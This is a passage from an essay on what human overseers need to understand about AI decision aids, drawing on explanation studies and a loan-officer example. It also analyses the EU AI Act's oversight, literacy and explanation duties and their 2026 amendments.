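| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% |

With the heatmap, factory workers accepted more of the correct predictions and rejected more of the wrong ones, while radiologists followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. The gap between how often people followed correct and wrong predictions grew from 80 to 96 percentage points among the factory workers, but only from 30 to 33 among the radiologists.

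A likely reason is that a worker can look at the marked spot and see whether a component is missing, while a radiologist may study a faint shadow on an X-ray and still be unsure what it is. Crowd workers with no factory experience gained nearly as much accuracy from the heatmaps on the circuit boards as factory workers did (6.3 points against 7.7), which suggests that checking these images takes little expertise. But the two experiments differed in other ways, and the AI's accuracy figures imply that it made only five mistakes in each, so the rates for overruling it depend on very few images.

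A loan officer is more like the radiologist. The officer can check whether a debt figure is out of date, but can't tell by looking at applicant 1272 whether they would repay the loan. A list of the inputs that mattered is therefore less useful for this decision than figures on how often the network has been wrong about similar applicants.

### Time

An air traffic controller may have seconds to act on a warning. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that lets controllers replay an AI agent's decisions step by step. Its developers intend the replay for training and validation, because so much detail would burden controllers unnecessarily during routine work. Explanations don't always slow the work, though. The factory workers spent about five seconds on each circuit board with or without the heatmap, which they could take in at a glance.

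A loan officer usually has time to read an explanation and ask for another document, but perhaps not for each of forty files in a day. The officer could learn in advance which kinds of files the network handles poorly, and then see a notice only when one of them comes up. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' warnings about unusual apartments worked much the same way.

### The cost of a mistake, and whether anyone can undo it

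If an extruder's new settings turn out badly, the operator can read the pressure from a sensor and change the settings back, though some plastic will be wasted. Operators can therefore learn how good the assistant's advice is by trying it. Heider and colleagues expect the assistant to get more autonomy, and less scrutiny, on parts of the line where a mistake would do little damage.

Missing a lung lesion is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study found 90.4% of the lesions on average whether or not they saw a heatmap, although the AI alone found only 71.4%. The heatmap seems to have made no difference here because the radiologists were so careful not to miss lesions.

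For the loan officer, the cost of a mistake determines how much checking is worthwhile. A check pays for itself if

chance of a mistake × share of mistakes the check catches × cost of a mistake > cost of the check

Suppose 20% of the network's "good" predictions are wrong and checking one takes $50 of the officer's time (invented figures). If a default would cost $10,000, checking is worthwhile even if it catches only one mistake in 30. If a default would cost $500, checking would have to catch more than half of them. On small loans, the officer might reasonably rely on the network's track record and skip the explanations.

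Wrong refusals are easier to reverse than bad loans, because the bank can still lend the money later, but only if someone notices the mistake.

### How much the system does by itself

REHAU's director expected operators to ask for fewer explanations as the assistant became more autonomous. The director expected process engineers to ask for more, because operators would know less about what the assistant had changed. This seems a plausible prediction of what people will ask for, but it is a poor guide to what they need. An operator who only supervises still has to notice when the system fails, which the crew of the *Royal Majesty* failed to do.

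The officer in the lending case works at something like REHAU's second level, because the network recommends and the officer decides. If the bank let the network refuse applicants automatically, the officer would mostly pass on its decisions, like the customer-facing operators in Tomsett and colleagues' loan example. The officer would then need an accurate reason to give applicants, and someone else would need to watch for groups that the network was wrongly refusing.

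### Having to justify a decision or repair the system

People who are responsible for a decision need reasons they can give to others. One of Hong and colleagues' participants had worked on a model that detects faults in oil pumps. Stopping a pump costs money, and a manager will ask the operator why it stopped. According to *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026), facility managers may also have to explain an AI system's failures to tenants or regulators.

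Participants from banks in Hong and colleagues' study said that staff need to be able to explain a refused loan to the customer. Sales representatives were often more curious about the reason than the customer was. They had an interest in granting more loans, so they looked for explanations that would help them turn a refusal into an approval. Such a representative might learn a lot about what changes the model's output without asking whether the original refusal was right.

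The loan officer therefore needs two kinds of information, and would need both even with a degree in machine learning. To decide whether to refuse applicant 1272, the officer needs to know how reliable the network is for similar applicants. To justify the refusal to the applicant, the officer needs to know which facts the network used, which a faithful feature attribution could show.

Repairing a system usually takes more understanding than using one. A data scientist may have to trace an error through the network, while the loan officer can only report it. An explanation that suits the data scientist can be useless to the loan officer. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) describes a system that monitors factory workers for fatigue and uses SHAP to identify the measurements that best predict it, such as chest movement and maximum heart rate. The dashboard shows a fatigue score but doesn't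 turn it into anything an operator or scheduler can act on immediately.

The bank's officers would need to know much more about how the network behaves if they were allowed to adjust it, for example by changing the score at which it refuses people. This would be true whether or not they had studied machine learning. REHAU's process engineers are already in that position, which is probably why they wanted to read every rule.

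## What European law asks of people who oversee AI systems

What an operator needs to know depends partly on the law. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Apart from bans, its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. One example on the European Commission's *AI Act* page is credit scoring that prevents someone from getting a loan. The lending network was trained on American data, but a bank that used a similar one on applicants in the EU would have to follow these rules once they start to apply to lending in December 2027.

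The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a lending model is a deployer, and one that builds its own would usually be both. The deployer assigns "human oversight" to the loan officer, who is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Act uses the word "operator" for companies such as providers and deployers. The European Commission publishes the current wording of the main duties online as *Article 13*, *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 86*.

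### What providers must supply

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that state its intended purpose, tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. "When appropriate", the instructions must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

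Article 13 requires providers to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". It therefore does not seem to require feature attributions, or any other explanation of individual outputs, if deployers can interpret the output without them. A thoroughly tested and documented black box might comply, which is close to what Shen recommends.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

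- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something is going wrong;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use it, or overrule it;
- stop it safely.

### What deployers must do

Under Article 26, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The article does not define "necessary" or mention machine-learning qualifications. Banks can meet their separate duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in financial services law. That exception covers only monitoring, so a bank would still have to choose and train suitable officers.

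Article 4 of the EU AI Act applies to all AI systems, whatever their risk. It requires companies to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI, taking into account their technical knowledge, experience, education and training. A bank could reasonably give its data scientists and its loan officers different courses.

### Which goal each duty serves

The Act does not distinguish between mechanistic understanding, functional understanding and calibrated trust, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

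| Provision | Requirement | What it mainly calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Instructions on purpose, accuracy and limitations | Functional understanding |
| Article 14(4)(a) | Ability to understand capacities and limitations | Functional understanding |
| Article 14(4)(b) | Awareness of over-reliance | Calibrated trust, but only against trusting too much |
| Article 14(4)(c) | Ability to interpret output correctly | Functional understanding |
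| Article 14(4)(d) | Ability to overrule the system | Calibrated trust, if people are to use this power well |
| Article 14(4)(e) | Ability to stop the system | Neither |
| Article 26(2) | Competence, training, authority and support | Whatever the tasks in Article 14 require |
| Article 4 | Support for AI literacy | General knowledge of AI |
| Article 86 | Explanation for the person affected | Functional understanding of one decision |

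None of these duties requires overseers to have a mechanistic understanding of the system. Article 14 lists the same abilities for all overseers, however much machine learning they know. Under Article 4, though, their technical knowledge affects how a company should train them.

The Act is also meant to build public trust. The European Commission writes that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) reports that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they hear that a human is involved, but that humans have been poor at overseeing algorithms. If both findings hold, a human overseer could raise the public's trust in a system without making the system more trustworthy.

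### What the loan officer would have to know

To interpret the network's output for applicant 1272, the officer would have to know that "bad" is a prediction of seriously late payment. The output doesn't show whether a smaller loan would be safe.

The officer would also have to know how often the network is wrong and which applicants it tends to be wrong about. If the network does much worse on people with short credit histories, the provider would probably have to disclose this under Article 13, either as a circumstance that affects accuracy or as performance for a particular group. But the provider could argue that people with short credit histories are not the kind of group the article means.

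A loan officer with no training in machine learning could notice that something is wrong by spotting an impossible record, such as one in which the average age of an applicant's accounts is greater than the age of their oldest account.

The panel of similar past cases would be harder to interpret, because it presents the network's own predictions as if they were repayment records. Even an officer with a degree in machine learning would misread it without seeing the code. A provider that supplied such a panel would arguably fail in its duty to enable overseers to interpret the output correctly.

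Finally, the officer would have to know how to overrule the network and be free to do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when an employer measures how many cases someone gets through, overruling a system should not harm that person's career. An officer who has to finish forty files in a day may have too little time to overrule the network, even with the authority to do so.

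The rules may not cover REHAU's extrusion assistant. AI in a product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that AI meant only to assist users, optimise performance or check quality for reasons unrelated to safety does not have a safety function. An assistant that recommends pressure settings seems to fit this description, unless its failure could endanger people. If the assistant is not high-risk, REHAU would still have to support its operators' AI literacy, but the Act would not require it to tell them when the assistant is likely to be wrong.

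### What the applicant could ask for

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the explanation should help people exercise their rights. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that it must enable them to challenge decisions.

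Article 86 does not clearly entitle applicant 1272 to be told how often the network is wrong about similar people, although this might be more useful for challenging the refusal than a list of the facts that counted most.

The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An AlgoSoc article argues that the right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains an equivalent one.

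The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so the officer's reliance on the network could matter legally. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The EU's Court of Justice held that what mattered was whether the final loan decision was decisively based on the automated score, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. A bank whose officers nearly always follow the network might be in this position.

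### What changed in 2026

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It weakened the literacy duty and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14.

The original Article 4, quoted by Data Protection Report (2025), required companies to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff as best they could. The new version requires them only to support the development of AI literacy, and states that they need not guarantee "any specific level" for any individual. According to the European Union, a strict duty did not suit every company and particularly burdened smaller ones. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports that the proposal of November 2025 would have replaced the duty altogether. In the final version, companies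 still have a duty, and the Commission and member states must help them fulfil it.

The change may be smaller in practice than it looks. The European Commission had already said that the original Article 4 did not require companies to measure their employees' knowledge of AI. A bank could therefore have run a course for its officers without checking whether they had learned anything.

The table shows the position in early December 2026:

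| Provision | Original start date | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | 2 February 2025 | In force, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Formally in force, but see below |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for listed uses such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Start on 2 August 2028 |

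Article 86 was not postponed, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. It is therefore unclear whether a refused applicant could use the right to an explanation before December 2027.

The high-risk rules will apply to a system put into service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Officers at a private bank might therefore work for years with an older lending network that the rules on oversight do not cover. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

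The delay is partly because the harmonised standards are late. These technical documents spell out how to meet the Act's requirements, and the law presumes that a system that follows them complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, has been published.

### Does awareness of over-reliance reduce it?

The main objection to Article 14(4)(b) is that it requires providers to make people aware of over-reliance but does not require anyone to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the requirement as a duty to notify, which they could meet by adding a paragraph to the manual.

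People can know about a bias and still be affected by it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A paragraph in a manual changes none of these. The experiments described earlier are only indirect evidence for the objection, because none of them tested a warning about over-reliance. Ventura and colleagues' warning about a system's limitations did little to improve calibration, while Buçinca and colleagues had more success reducing over-reliance by making people commit to an answer first.

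A warning about automation bias could make decisions worse even if it led people to defer less to the system. Suppose an officer who has always followed the lending network reads such a warning and starts overruling the network for 25 applicants in every 100, chosen more or less at random. On average, the officer will correct seven of the network's 28 mistakes but reverse 18 of its 72 correct predictions, so the number of correct decisions will fall from 72 to 61. To benefit from the warning, the officer would also have to know when the network is likely to be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about overcorrection, and note that the Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

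They also argue that the law is wrong to place the duty only on providers. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control workload, training and accountability, which also affect over-reliance. For example, a software company can't stop a bank from giving an officer forty files a day.

The duty would also be hard to enforce. A single bad decision rarely proves that someone relied too much on a system, and people may disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. The employer might still consider the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies less on such statistics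 than on context. They think courts would, for now, have to depend on expert witnesses, who could check, for example, whether overseers had approved decisions too quickly to have read them.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest a stricter reading of the law. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so they think measures that fail to make people aware of the problem should not count. They also read Article 26 as giving deployers a share of the duty. Because a court might reject either reading, they propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. They chose standards partly because they thought an amendment to the Act was unlikely. The EU amended the Act a year later but left this wording unchanged, and most of the standards are still unfinished, so companies have little official guidance on what would be enough.

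Other researchers have proposed more practical measures. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14(4)(b) into six questions for companies, such as whether the system offers alternatives instead of a single prediction and whether more than one person checks each case. Only the last question is about awareness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases the system is known to get wrong.

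A bank could test its oversight on old loans, since it knows which borrowers repaid. It could show officers the original applications with the network's predictions and record how often they followed correct and incorrect predictions. The results would also give a regulator some evidence of whether oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would require something so expensive for every high-risk system. A bank's test should cost less than most because the files already exist. However, those files can't show how officers would do on the kinds of applicants the bank has always refused.
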